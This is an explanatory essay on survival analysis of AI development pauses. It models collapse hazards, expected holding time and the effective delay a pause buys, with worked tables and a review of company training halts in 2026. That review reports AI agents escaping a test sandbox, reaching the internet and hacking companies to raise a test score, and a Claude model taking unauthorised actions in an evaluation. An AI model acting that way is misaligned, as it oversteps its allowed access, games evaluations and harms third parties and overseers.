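# How long an AI pause would hold, and how much delay it can be expected to buy

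## How a survival curve describes a pause

A pause on frontier AI development is an agreed or imposed halt to building AI systems more capable than the best existing ones. A small number of companies train the most capable systems in large data centres full of specialised chips. A company can stop voluntarily, a government can order the companies under its law to stop, or several governments can bind themselves by treaty. The usual purpose is to give researchers time to learn how to keep more powerful systems under human control. Proposals vary in strictness. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes limits on the size of new training runs (the long computations that produce a model), ranging from a mild slowdown to a full stop.

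A pause planned for ten years may end in its third. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, doubts that a halt could last for decades, because parties may pull out when their political leadership changes, many actors could build dangerous AI, and outsiders can hardly verify that a country has stopped its research on algorithms. Better algorithms need less computing power for the same result, so any hardware that escapes the pause becomes more dangerous every year. Carlsmith estimates that, at the recent pace of improvement, a rogue project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and a project with a hundredth of it in about four and a half. That pace might well drop during a pause. Carlsmith still thinks that a large coalition could hold a pause for at least a few years.

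*Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post about a proposed US–Chinese agreement on AI, names the agreement's collapse as the biggest risk of moving too slowly under it. Its examples of how long arms control agreements last are START and New START, the treaties on long-range nuclear weapons between Washington and Moscow, which together held for a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years.

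Anyone who drafts a pause therefore has to choose its length without knowing how long it will last. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for a halt, advises world leaders to weigh the risks and benefits of different lengths. To do that, they need a way to estimate how many years of delay to expect from each length. Asking for twenty years instead of ten doubles the stated length, but how much it adds to the expected delay depends on how likely the pause is to reach its eleventh year. If that is very unlikely, the longer demand adds almost nothing.

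### One hundred imagined pauses

The nominal length of a pause, L, is how long the parties mean it to last. The collapse time, T, is when the pause would break down if it had no end date. Nobody knows T in advance, so the model treats it as random, with some dates more likely than others. A real pause ends when it collapses or reaches its scheduled end, whichever comes first, so it lasts for the smaller of T and L.

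This example follows 100 pauses, each nominally ten years long, that nobody could tell apart on the day they begin. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Year | Holding at start | Collapse during the year | Risk of collapse in the year | Holding at end | Pause-years in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 90 | 95 |
| 2 | 90 | 18 | 20% | 72 | 81 |
| 3 | 72 | 18 | 25% | 54 | 63 |
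| 4 | 54 | 10 | 19% | 44 | 49 |
| 5 | 44 | 8 | 18% | 36 | 40 |
| 6 | 36 | 6 | 17% | 30 | 33 |
| 7 | 30 | 4 | 13% | 26 | 28 |
| 8 | 26 | 2 | 8% | 24 | 25 |
| 9 | 24 | 2 | 8% | 22 | 23 |
| 10 | 22 | 2 | 9% | 20 | 21 |

The column of pauses still holding gives the survival curve, S(t), which is the probability that the pause is still holding at time t. The curve starts at 1, because every pause holds on its first day, and it never rises. In the table, S(3) is 0.54 and S(10) is 0.20.

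The risk column is a yearly version of the hazard rate, h, which is the risk of collapse per unit of time given that the pause has held so far. Eighteen pauses collapse in the second year and eighteen in the third, but the risk rises from 20% to 25% because fewer pauses remain at the start of the third year. A party that has kept to the pause for two years should use the 25% to judge the next year, while a party judging on the first day whether the pause will fail in its third year should use 18 in 100.

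Strictly, a hazard rate applies to an instant and not to a whole year, and hazards add up over time in a way that yearly percentages do not. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, explains the conversion for the hazard of an AI catastrophe, and the same arithmetic works for the collapse of a pause. A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year makes a cumulative hazard of 0.12. The probability that the event happens within the year is then 1 − e^(−0.12), about 11%, a little under 12% because an event that happened in March cannot happen for the first time in June. Going the other way, the 25% risk in the third row corresponds to an average hazard rate of about 0.29 a year. In general

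S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du),

so anyone who knows the hazard at every moment knows the whole survival curve, and the reverse holds too. (The textbook treatment in *Chapter 14 Survival Models* writes H(t) for the cumulative hazard, the integral in that formula. It is a different quantity from the expected holding time H(L) below.)

### Expected holding time is an area

The expected holding time, H(L), is the average time a pause of nominal length L stays in force, counting pauses that collapse early. There are two ways to calculate it from the table.

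One way to calculate the average length of a pause is to add up how long each one holds. If collapses happen, on average, halfway through the year, the ten pauses that collapse in the first year hold for an average of half a year, and the eighteen that collapse in the second hold for an average of a year and a half. The twenty in the last group of the table never collapse, so they hold for the full ten-year term. The total for all the groups is 458 pause-years, or 4.58 years per pause.

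The other way is to go year by year. The first year begins with 100 pauses in force and finishes with 90, so it contributes about 95 pause-years; the second contributes 81, and so on down the last column. That column also adds up to 458, as it must, because both methods count the same pause-years in a different order. On a graph of the share of pauses still holding against time, each year's contribution is the strip of area under the curve for that year. The expected holding time is the whole area under the survival curve from the start of the pause to its scheduled end:

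H(L) = E[min(T, L)] = ∫₀ᴸ S(t) dt.

E stands for the average over all possible collapse times, and min(T, L) for the smaller of T and L. The identity holds for any survival curve and doesn't require yearly steps. To see why, imagine a stopwatch that runs only while the pause is in force. Its final reading is min(T, L). At any moment t before L, the chance that the stopwatch is running is the chance that the pause still holds, which is S(t). Adding up those chances from 0 to L gives the average final reading.

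Medical statisticians call this quantity the restricted mean survival time. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, describe it as average survival from time zero to a chosen point, and estimate it by the area under the survival curve up to that point. They recommend it for trials that compare two treatments when the ratio between the hazard rates changes during the trial, so that no single ratio describes the difference. *Augmenting the logrank test in the design of clinical trials* calls it, more plainly, life expectancy over a fixed number of years. In that sense, the imagined pauses have a ten-year life expectancy of 4.58 years.

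A single pause can last much longer or shorter than the average. Here the average falls in the fifth year, but only eight of the hundred pauses collapse that year, while 46 collapse by the end of the third year and 20 run their full term. If a safety project needed five unbroken years and was worthless without them, S(5), which is 36%, would be a better guide than H. H also gives late years the same weight as early ones, whereas Carlsmith expects the first few years to be the most valuable for alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

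### What one more month is worth

Suppose the parties consider lengthening the ten-year pause by a month. In 80 of the 100 cases the extension adds nothing, because the pause has already collapsed. In the other 20 it adds about a month, so the average gain is about a fifth of a month, or six days. The same extension to a five-year pause adds an average of about eleven days, because 36 of the 100 pauses are still in force after five years.

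For each unit of added length, a short extension therefore adds S(L) to the expected holding time, where S(L) is the chance that the pause is still holding when the extension begins. In other words, the derivative of H(L) is S(L), because moving the right-hand edge of the area under the survival curve outwards adds a thin strip of height S(L).

Because S never rises, each year added to a pause's planned length adds at most as much to its average duration as the year before. In the table, a pause planned for five years lasts 3.28 years on average, and planning for ten adds another 1.30. We can also limit what a longer plan would add without knowing what happens after year ten. S is 0.20 at that point and cannot rise, so extending the plan from ten years to twenty adds at most ten times 0.20, or two years, on average.

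The gain from a longer term depends on every risk the pause must first survive. For the imagined pauses, most of the fall in their chance of survival comes in the first four years. They are fairly stable in years eight to ten, with a yearly risk of 8% or 9%, but that alone is a poor reason for a negotiator to ask for more time at the end, because the late risk only affects how fast the gain shrinks from then on. Lowering the risk in the second year would raise the whole curve after it and make every later year more valuable.

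S(L) is a value judged from the first day of the pause. A government whose pause is still intact at the end of year ten knows that it is among the 20 that lasted, so a month's extension agreed then is worth nearly a full month.

Saturation is the point beyond which a longer nominal length adds almost nothing to expected holding time. The threshold for "almost nothing" is a matter of choice, but by most standards the imagined pauses have not reached saturation at ten years, when each added month of nominal length still adds a fifth of a month. Whether they ever reach it depends on what happens after year ten, which the table does not show. If the twenty survivors all fail in year eleven, extending the nominal length beyond that year adds nothing. If they are so well established that they never collapse, each further year of nominal length adds a fifth of a year, and the pauses never reach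 saturation.

### Where the model comes from and what it assumes

The hazard rate, the survival curve and the area identity are standard statistics, and they apply to light bulbs and cancer patients as well as to treaties. People debating AI have given reasons to expect a pause to collapse and have worried about asking for too much time, but they have mostly made both points without math, as Astral Codex Ten does when it discusses nuclear treaties. No published work on AI appears to combine these points with the statistics to derive the expected delay from the length of pause demanded.

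*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) is a game-theory model of a pause between two rival countries. Computing power keeps growing while both are paused, so a country that cheats late catches up faster than one that cheats early. In the worked example, the follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen frontier if it cheated at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it cheated two years in. Once that time falls below 6.89 months, which happens at month 18.9 of a proposed 36-month pause, deterring a cheat takes more monitoring than the two countries are willing to pay for. Gan warns that month 18.9 is a boundary that follows from the chosen inputs, not an estimated treaty lifetime. A pause could fail earlier, since racing remains a stable outcome of the game throughout, and pressure from outside the game might hold it together for longer. If month 18.9 were a known collapse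 date, the survival curve would stay at 1 until then and drop to zero, and a 36-month pause would last only 18.9 months. The model gives a reason for the hazard to change with time, but it doesn't provide collapse probabilities.

The curve has to be based on evidence, and a first guess at its shape can be wrong. For example, Ord's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (Forethought, 2025) used the same mathematics to describe how AI agents fail at long tasks. A constant hazard fit the data reasonably well, but Ord later concluded from a new analysis by Gus Hamilton that the hazard probably declines as the task goes on.

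The simplest form of the model also assumes that a pause stays fully in force until the day it collapses completely, which may not be true of real pauses. Carlsmith thinks it is misleading to picture a single pause that ends like a dam bursting. He would prefer restraint that continues at each new level of capability, with standards that adjust if unapproved projects start to catch up. A pause of that kind can lose half its effect without collapsing on any particular date.

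It also counts each month the pause holds as one month's delay to AI. The effective delay is how much later a given capability arrives because of the pause. This is what ultimately matters, and it can be shorter than the time the pause holds. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes the objection that chips keep improving during a pause and companies then make up the lost progress in one jump.

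The assumption that matters most for choosing a length is that the hazard does not depend on the length demanded. This is safe in a clinical trial, because no patient dies sooner when the analysis runs to ten years instead of five. But the length of a pause is a term of the deal, and the parties react to it. A government that would accept a three-year pause might refuse a ten-year one or start preparing to cheat, and another might invest in inspections only if the pause is long enough to justify them. In either case, changing L changes the survival curve, so S(L) read off the old curve no longer gives the gain from a longer pause. Demanding a longer pause can then reduce the expected holding time, or raise it by more than the length added.

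## A pause with the same risk of collapse every year

The simplest survival curve comes from a constant hazard rate. For example, a pause might have a nominal length of ten years and a hazard of h = 0.2 a year. These numbers and all values of h below are illustrative, since nobody has measured the hazard of an AI pause.

When h is constant, the cumulative hazard after t years is simply h times t, so the general formula for the survival curve shrinks to

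S(t) = e^(−ht).

At h = 0.2, the pause has an 82% chance of getting through its first year, a 37% chance of reaching the end of its fifth and a 13.5% chance of running the full ten. The expected holding time is the area under this curve:

H(L) = ∫₀ᴸ e^(−ht) dt = (1 − e^(−hL))/h.

For the ten-year pause that is (1 − 0.1353)/0.2, or 4.32 years.

The same formula can be derived without calculus. A hazard of 0.2 a year means one collapse, on average, for every five years that pauses spend in force. So if a pause spends an average of H(L) years in force, its chance of collapsing before the scheduled end is h × H(L). That chance is also 1 − S(L), so H(L) = (1 − S(L)) / h.

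This argument also shows why H(L) has a ceiling. A pause can collapse only once, so h × H(L) cannot exceed 1, and H(L) cannot exceed 1/h. At h = 0.2 the ceiling is five years, which is how long a permanent ban with that hazard would hold on average. The ten-year pause would hold for only eight months less on average.

### Yearly risks and half-lives

People usually think in yearly probabilities, such as a 20% chance that a pause fails within a year. If p is that probability, the chance of surviving the year is 1 − p, which must equal e^(−h), so

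h = −ln(1 − p).

A yearly risk of 20% is therefore a hazard of 0.223, with a ceiling of 4.5 years, while a hazard of 0.2 is a yearly risk of 18.1%. The difference between yearly risk and hazard hardly matters for small risks but grows quickly. At a yearly risk of 50%, the hazard is 0.69 and the ceiling is 1.4 years. Using 0.5 as the hazard would give a ceiling of two years.

The half-life, the time by which the pause is as likely as not to have collapsed, is ln 2/h, or about 0.69/h. For h = 0.2 it is 3.5 years. That is less than the five-year average for a pause with no end date, because a few very long-lived pauses pull the average up. Ord notes in his essay on AI agents that when the hazard is constant, the half-life is the median remaining lifetime from any starting point. A pause with h = 0.2 that has already held for six years has even odds of holding for another 3.5 years.

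The essay's rule that doubling the duration squares the probability of getting through it also applies to pauses. Our pause has a 13.5% chance of lasting ten years, so its chance of lasting twenty is 13.5% of 13.5%, or 1.8%.

Half-lives are probably the easiest way to turn someone's judgement into a hazard. If the risk is constant, an adviser who gives a pause a one in four chance of surviving ten years implies a half-life of five years. The hazard is then 0.139 per year and the ceiling is 7.2 years.

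### When more length stops helping

The table gives the expected holding time in years for three illustrative hazards.

| Hazard a year | Yearly risk | Half-life | L = 1 | L = 5 | L = 10 | L = 20 | L = 30 | No end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 6.9 | 0.95 | 3.93 | 6.32 | 8.65 | 9.50 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 18.1% | 3.5 | 0.91 | 3.16 | 4.32 | 4.91 | 4.99 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 39.3% | 1.4 | 0.79 | 1.84 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |

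At h = 0.2, doubling the nominal length from ten years to twenty adds 0.585 years, or about seven months, to the average time the pause holds. We can treat the second decade as a separate ten-year pause that starts only if the first runs its full term, which has a 13.5% chance of happening. Because the hazard is constant, the second pause would also hold for 4.32 years on average if it started, and 13.5% of 4.32 years is 0.585 years.

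The same doubling adds 2.3 years at a lower hazard (h = 0.1) but only about five days at a higher one (h = 0.5).

To put a number on saturation, one has to choose how close to the ceiling is close enough. The share of the ceiling that a pause attains is H(L) divided by 1/h, which is 1 − e^(−hL). That share is 90% when hL equals ln 10, or about 2.3, so the saturation length on this standard is

L = 2.3/h.

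That is 23 years for h = 0.1, 11.5 years for h = 0.2 and 4.6 years for h = 0.5. A stricter standard takes longer to meet. At h = 0.2, reaching 95% of the ceiling takes 15 years and reaching 99% takes 23.

Under a constant hazard, a pause's chance of running its full term, e^(−hL), equals the share of the ceiling it fails to attain. A pause with a 10% chance of reaching its scheduled end therefore attains 90% of the ceiling. If negotiators think their proposal has a 40% chance of running its full term, it attains only 60% of the ceiling, whatever its scheduled length.

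This allows a check on some informal arguments about how long a pause should be. Astral Codex Ten argues that a US–Chinese agreement would probably fall apart if the parties did nothing with it for fifty years, so they should plan to get what they want from it within a decade or two. If "probably" means even odds, the half-life is fifty years and the hazard is about 0.014 per year. A twenty-year pause would then hold for 17.5 years on average, and one more year of nominal length would still add about nine months. If the chance of failure within fifty years is instead 90%, going from ten years to twenty still adds five years of expected holding time. A deal that is very unlikely to last fifty years can therefore still be worth extending well past its first decade, so the case for a decade or two has to rest on something else. The post also gives other reasons, including chips hidden from inspectors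 and steadily improving hardware, which suggest a hazard that rises with time.

### Adding years or adding durability

If the drafters of the ten-year pause can win only one more concession, halving the hazard would add more time than doubling the length. Doubling the length raises the expected holding time from 4.32 years to 4.91, a gain of seven months. Halving the hazard, perhaps through better inspections or a procedure for settling disputes, raises it from 4.32 years to 6.32, a gain of two years.

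A modest cut in the hazard raises the expected holding time as much as the extra decade does. Lowering h from 0.2 to about 0.164, which reduces the yearly risk of collapse from 18% to 15%, also brings the expected holding time to 4.91 years.

For a shorter pause the ranking reverses. The next table keeps the starting hazard at 0.2 and varies the nominal length.

| Original length (years) | Chance of running full term | Expected holding time | With length doubled | With hazard halved |
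|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 0.91 | 1.65 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 55% | 2.26 | 3.49 | 2.59 |
| 6 | 30% | 3.49 | 4.55 | 4.51 |
| 10 | 14% | 4.32 | 4.91 | 6.32 |
| 20 | 2% | 4.91 | 5.00 | 8.65 |

A one-year pause loses only about a month, on average, to early collapse. Halving the hazard recovers roughly half of that month, while a second year of nominal length adds almost nine. In general, when hL is small,

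H(L) ≈ L − hL²/2,

where the second term is the time lost to early collapse. A lower hazard can only win back some of that term, while a longer term increases L itself.

The share of its planned length that a pause lasts, on average, depends only on hL, the yearly hazard times the planned length. A long pause can therefore last for as large a share as a short one if its hazard is low enough. With a hazard of 0.02, a ten-year pause lasts 9.1 years on average. Halving the hazard raises that to 9.5 years, while doubling the planned length instead raises it to 16.5 years.

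The crossover has an exact position. Write y for e^(−hL/2). Doubling the length gives an expected holding time of (1 − y⁴)/h, and halving the hazard gives 2(1 − y)/h. The two are equal when

1 + y + y² + y³ = 2,

which has the solution y ≈ 0.544, or hL ≈ 1.22. The original pause's chance of running its full term is y², about 30%. If the pause as drafted has a better chance than that of reaching its scheduled end, doubling the length adds more. If its chance is worse, halving the hazard adds more. At h = 0.2 the line falls at a nominal length of 6.1 years.

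Negotiators can also accept a shorter pause in exchange for a lower risk of collapse. A pause at h = 0.1 needs a nominal length of only 5.7 years to match the 4.32 years that a ten-year pause at h = 0.2 is expected to stay in force. If giving up four years of nominal length would persuade the other side to accept terms that halve the risk of collapse, the expected time in force would not fall. Similarly, a seven-year pause at h = 0.1 holds for as long, on average, as a permanent ban at h = 0.2.

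These comparisons measure the gains from each change but not how hard it would be to secure. Extending the term in a draft agreement from ten years to twenty requires no new mechanisms, though the other side may want a great deal in return. Halving the annual risk of collapse may be impossible if most of that risk comes from events the parties don't control.

### What a constant hazard assumes

The standard justification for a constant hazard is that collapses come from independent outside shocks, such as an election, a war scare or a financial crisis. Suppose an average of 0.8 shocks a year arrive at random, and each has a one-in-four chance of ending the pause. The hazard is then 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 a year. It stays at 0.2 only if shocks keep arriving at the same rate and each new one is as likely to end the pause as the first.

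If the risk of collapse is the same every year, a pause that has lasted eight quiet years is as likely to collapse in its ninth year as it was in its first. This assumes that a pause doesn't become more stable as inspectors settle in and officials get used to working together. It also assumes that a pause doesn't weaken as companies grow impatient or the temptation to cheat slowly increases. Both effects could be present and cancel out, but there is no particular reason to expect them to.

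Political scientists have debated whether governments face a constant risk of collapse. The comparison with a pause is reasonable because a coalition cabinet is also an agreement among rivals, any of whom may walk out, and the next scheduled election gives it something like a nominal length. Earlier researchers had tried to predict how long cabinets last from their features at formation, such as the number of parties, but had explained no more than about 30% of the variation. Browne, Frendreis and Gleiber (1986), in *Dissolution of Governments in Scandinavia*, borrowed a different approach from the statistics of machine failure. In their account, a cabinet falls when a critical event ends a partner's willingness to continue, and the timing of that event has little to do with how solid the cabinet was at the start. If such events occur at random and at a constant rate, cabinet lifetimes follow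 an exponential curve. Previous studies of twelve Western countries and of Italy had found roughly that pattern.

Browne and colleagues then looked at what ended 93 governments in Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden between 1945 and 1980, and found that the causes were much less random than the model requires. Regularly scheduled elections were the most common cause, at more than a third of the total, and people knew roughly when they were coming. The events closest to random shocks, scandals and the illness or death of a minister, made up only a quarter of the endings that did not involve an election. Economic issues figured in more than half of the endings other than scheduled elections.

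Nearly a third of the governments fell after a series of events rather than a single one. In Finland, the partners in Miettunen's second government quarrelled over taxes almost from the start. Miettunen offered to resign, the president refused, and the parties reached a compromise. They had the same quarrel over the next budget, and this time the president accepted the resignation. This cabinet seems to have been less safe in its last months than in its first.

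An exponential curve can fit a large set of collapses even when many of the individual collapses look nothing like random shocks. The fit also varies by country. In earlier work, the same researchers found that the exponential model fit best in Finland, where the average government lasted 15 months, and less well in Norway, Sweden and Iceland, where the average was 28 months. The model may describe fragile agreements better than ones that usually survive until a known date.

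Direct tests of whether the hazard changes over time have also disagreed. One pair of researchers thought that the risk rose over a cabinet's life, and another pair found that it fell for individual leaders. Alt and King (1994), in *Transfers of Governmental Power*, defended a constant risk against both. They concluded that the risk for cabinets is constant across the range of durations that matters most for theory, while the risk for leaders in countries with cabinet government is more likely to rise than fall if it changes at all. Five years later, Diermeier and Stevenson (1999), in *Cabinet survival and competing risks*, were still trying to resolve the dispute. Since researchers disagree this much about well-documented cabinets, nobody can be sure how the hazard would change over an AI pause, for which there is far less historical evidence.

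There are specific reasons to doubt that an AI pause would have the same risk of collapse every year. Gan's model gives one reason to expect the risk to rise, since growing computing power shortens the time left to respond to a secret breakout. Even if h is constant, someone unsure whether it is 0.1 or 0.5 should not use the average for every year, because a pause that survives its early years is more likely to have the lower h.

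A constant hazard is still a sensible starting point because it needs only one number and makes departures from it easy to see. It can also be used to build more realistic curves. Royston and Parmar design clinical trials using hazards that are constant within each period but can change between periods. A pause could likewise have one hazard before an election and another after it.

Assuming a constant yearly risk can give misleading estimates of delay. In the hundred imagined ten-year pauses, the yearly risk peaked at 25% in the third year and then fell below 10%, and twenty pauses ran their full term. A constant hazard of 0.161 produces the same 20% survival at ten years, but it implies an expected holding time of 4.97 years. The true figure was 4.58 years because the collapses came early. That five-month error is tolerable for most purposes, but the value of a second decade is harder to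 estimate. With the constant hazard, extending the pauses to twenty years adds 12 months on average. If the hazard instead stays at about 0.087, its level in years eight to ten, the extension adds 16 months.

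## The company pauses of 2026 and the delay a held pause buys

Nobody has measured how likely an AI pause is to end in a given period, but in 2026 two leading companies halted some of their own training. OpenAI did so twice, and Anthropic did so in the summer and began a second delay in November. These halts are less useful for estimating how long a joint pause would last, where they help little, than for estimating how much later AI capabilities arrive when a pause holds.

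### What the companies stopped

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted version fairly quickly, then went through the remaining work job by job.

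OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, for two weeks, but only for the latest models intended for release. When it announced the pause on 18 August, smaller training runs were going ahead, but the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. A second reason to slow down was preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might be good enough at hacking to count as "Critical" under OpenAI's own safety policy, which committed the company to pausing development at that threshold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused any part of development over safety.

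The second halt was shorter and broader. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. When OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* in November, frontier training was running again without live internet access, and a central system could cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

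In mid-August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its latest risk report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But within three weeks it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the pause followed two incidents. In one, a Claude model took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

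Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote two essays in favour of slowing down. The first, from September, proposes that companies give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek safety coordination with China while keeping its export controls. The second, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes legislation and describes steps Anthropic is taking on its own. It still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

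One of those steps is a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining the company's next model. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns from a vast body of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei writes that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the files that make up a trained model, from theft. The other step is that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei describes this as an experiment and suggests a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all frontier companies.

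### Three months without a collapse

None of these halts is known to have collapsed. OpenAI's two pauses lasted a total of about 25 days, Anthropic's summer pause lasted several weeks, and its pretraining delay had lasted about a month at most by early December. A generous estimate of their combined length is three months.

Three months without a pause ending are compatible with very different hazards. The chance of such a record would be 86% if the hazard were 0.05 a month and 97% if it were 0.01. A pause with no end date would last 20 months on average at the first hazard and more than eight years at the second. That difference matters a great deal to a negotiator, but we can't tell from the record which hazard is closer to the truth. Even a hazard of 0.5 a month, at which pauses last two months on average, would produce such a record 22% of the time.

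The record is also selective, because both companies disclosed their summer pauses after the fact. If either had started a pause and dropped it after three days, the public might never have heard of it.

More data on companies pausing their own work would not help much, because a company's own pause and a joint pause fail in different ways. OpenAI decided for itself when the new controls were good enough and restarted work as it met them. It had no partner that could withdraw and no promised date to keep. Unlike a company's own pause, a joint pause also needs monitoring to deter cheating, as in Gan's model of two rival countries.

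A company that pauses alone faces rivals who are still training. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which cites "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no laboratory can slow down alone. A joint pause would relieve some of that pressure but add the risks of cheating and withdrawal, so it could be more or less likely to end in any given month than a single company's pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Such a pause would also be easier to learn from, because observers would know its terms in advance and could see whether the parties kept them.

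### Why six weeks can buy three days

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives a median estimate of two to three days for the effective delay from Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining. The estimate comes from a model of how AI speeds up AI research, developed by the AI Futures Project, the AI forecasting group where Lifland works. If it is right, each week of the pause delays AI development by half a day or less.

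The pause would cause little delay mainly because Anthropic's research doesn't stop. Its staff can keep looking for better algorithms, and the chips set aside for pretraining can do other work. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the pause would cause even less delay. Lifland's group, however, thinks its model slightly underestimates the delay.

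Amodei calls the same six weeks very substantial compared with the gap between American companies, which is rarely more than a few months. The AI Futures Project instead estimates the effective delay, which is how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. For the world as a whole, that delay could be even smaller if another company reaches the capability first.

The 14-day waiting period would cause a longer delay, assuming Anthropic keeps it throughout takeoff, the period in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development. Lifland estimates that it would delay an AI that matches the best human AI researchers, and so fully automates AI research, by a median of about two weeks. The estimated delay for an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work is about four weeks.

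Häggström (2026) makes a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If there are six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it, six 14-day waits add at most 84 days of delay. Häggström, who thinks Anthropic should stop altogether, considers this estimate generous because it assumes no progress during the waits. The AI Futures Project's four weeks is a third of that. During each wait, researchers can still use the previous model, so the company loses only the extra speed the new one would have given them.

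A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These numbers assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model, assumptions Lifland calls generous. All the estimates are medians of wide distributions. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an international agreement.

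### When compute grows during a pause

A complete halt to capability research would buy more delay, but the delay can still be much shorter than the halt. One reason, in Gan's model of a single AI company, is that the company's stock of computing power, or compute, keeps growing while its research is paused, so the research goes faster when it resumes than it would have gone at the original date.

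The model covers takeoff from when an AI fully automates software engineering to when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. In the model, this takes 18 months at full speed. That figure is a judgement from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 set of proposals for domestic regulation. Gan stresses that the scenario's numbers are not estimates.

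The calculation assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles research speed. A company that devotes a constant share of its compute to research therefore doubles its research capacity every year. This is a continuous growth rate of γ = ln 2/12, or about 0.058 a month. More capable models also speed up research, but that boost depends only on the level of capability reached, not on when the company reaches it.

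The whole climb therefore takes a fixed amount of work. Let capacity be one unit a month when takeoff begins. At full speed the company does

∫₀¹⁸ e^(γu) du = (e^(18γ) − 1)/γ ≈ 31.7

units of work by month 18. Now suppose that a pause begins at the first milestone and holds for t months, after which the company resumes with its usual share of compute. It reaches the last milestone at month 18 + g(t), where g(t) is the delay. By then it has done

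(e^(γ(18 + g)) − e^(γt))/γ

units. The two totals must be equal, which gives

g(t) = (1/γ) ln[1 + (e^(γt) − 1)e^(−18γ)].

For a twelve-month pause, e^(γt) is 2 and e^(−18γ) is 0.354. The delay is ln(1.354)/0.0578, or 5.2 months, which matches the figure Gan reports.

Counting the lost work gives the same result. The company loses 17.3 units of work by pausing for a year at the start. It makes them up after month 18, when its capacity has grown from one unit a month to 2.8 and is still rising, so catching up takes a little over five months.

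Earlier milestones are delayed more. A capability just beyond the starting point arrives the full twelve months late, because the company has had no time to catch up. The halfway point, which the company would reach at about month 15 at full speed, arrives about six months late. A pause therefore delays capabilities that come early in takeoff by nearly as long as it holds.

The delay also depends on how long takeoff lasts. With the same growth in compute, a year's pause delays the last milestone by 8.1 months if takeoff lasts nine months, but by only 2.0 months if it lasts 36 months. In a slow takeoff, most of the work happens late, when compute is abundant, so the work lost at the start is quick to make up.

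If compute did not grow at all, each month of the pause would add a month of delay. Gan takes the growth as given, but a real pause might reduce it. Investors might buy fewer chips if nobody could use them to train better models, and an agreement could limit chip production directly. In either case, the delay would be closer to the length of the pause. If research on algorithms continued in secret, the delay would be shorter than the formula gives.

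### Collapse and catching up together

A pause can thus lose delay by collapsing early and by letting compute build up while it holds. To combine the two effects, recall the stopwatch that runs only while the pause is in force. Its average final reading is the expected holding time. Now let it advance by g′(t) for each unit of time instead of by one, where g′(t) is the extra delay from holding slightly longer at time t. Its average reading is then the expected effective delay:

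E[g(min(T, L))] = ∫₀ᴸ g′(t) S(t) dt.

Suppose, as an illustration, that the hazard of collapse is 0.05 a month. Such a pause is fragile, with a 45% chance of collapsing within a year. If its nominal length is twelve months, it can be expected to hold for (1 − e^(−0.6))/0.05, or 9.0 months. The expected effective delay for the last milestone is 3.9 months, about a third of the nominal length. Most of the shortfall comes from growing compute, since the delay would be only 5.2 months even if the pause were certain to hold.

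The next table applies the same hazard to other nominal lengths. All figures are in months.

| Nominal length | Delay if it runs full term | Expected holding time | Expected effective delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 5.2 | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| 24 | 12.5 | 14.0 | 6.8 |
| 36 | 21.6 | 16.7 | 8.9 |
| 60 | 43.0 | 19.0 | 10.9 |
| No end date | – | 20.0 | 11.9 |

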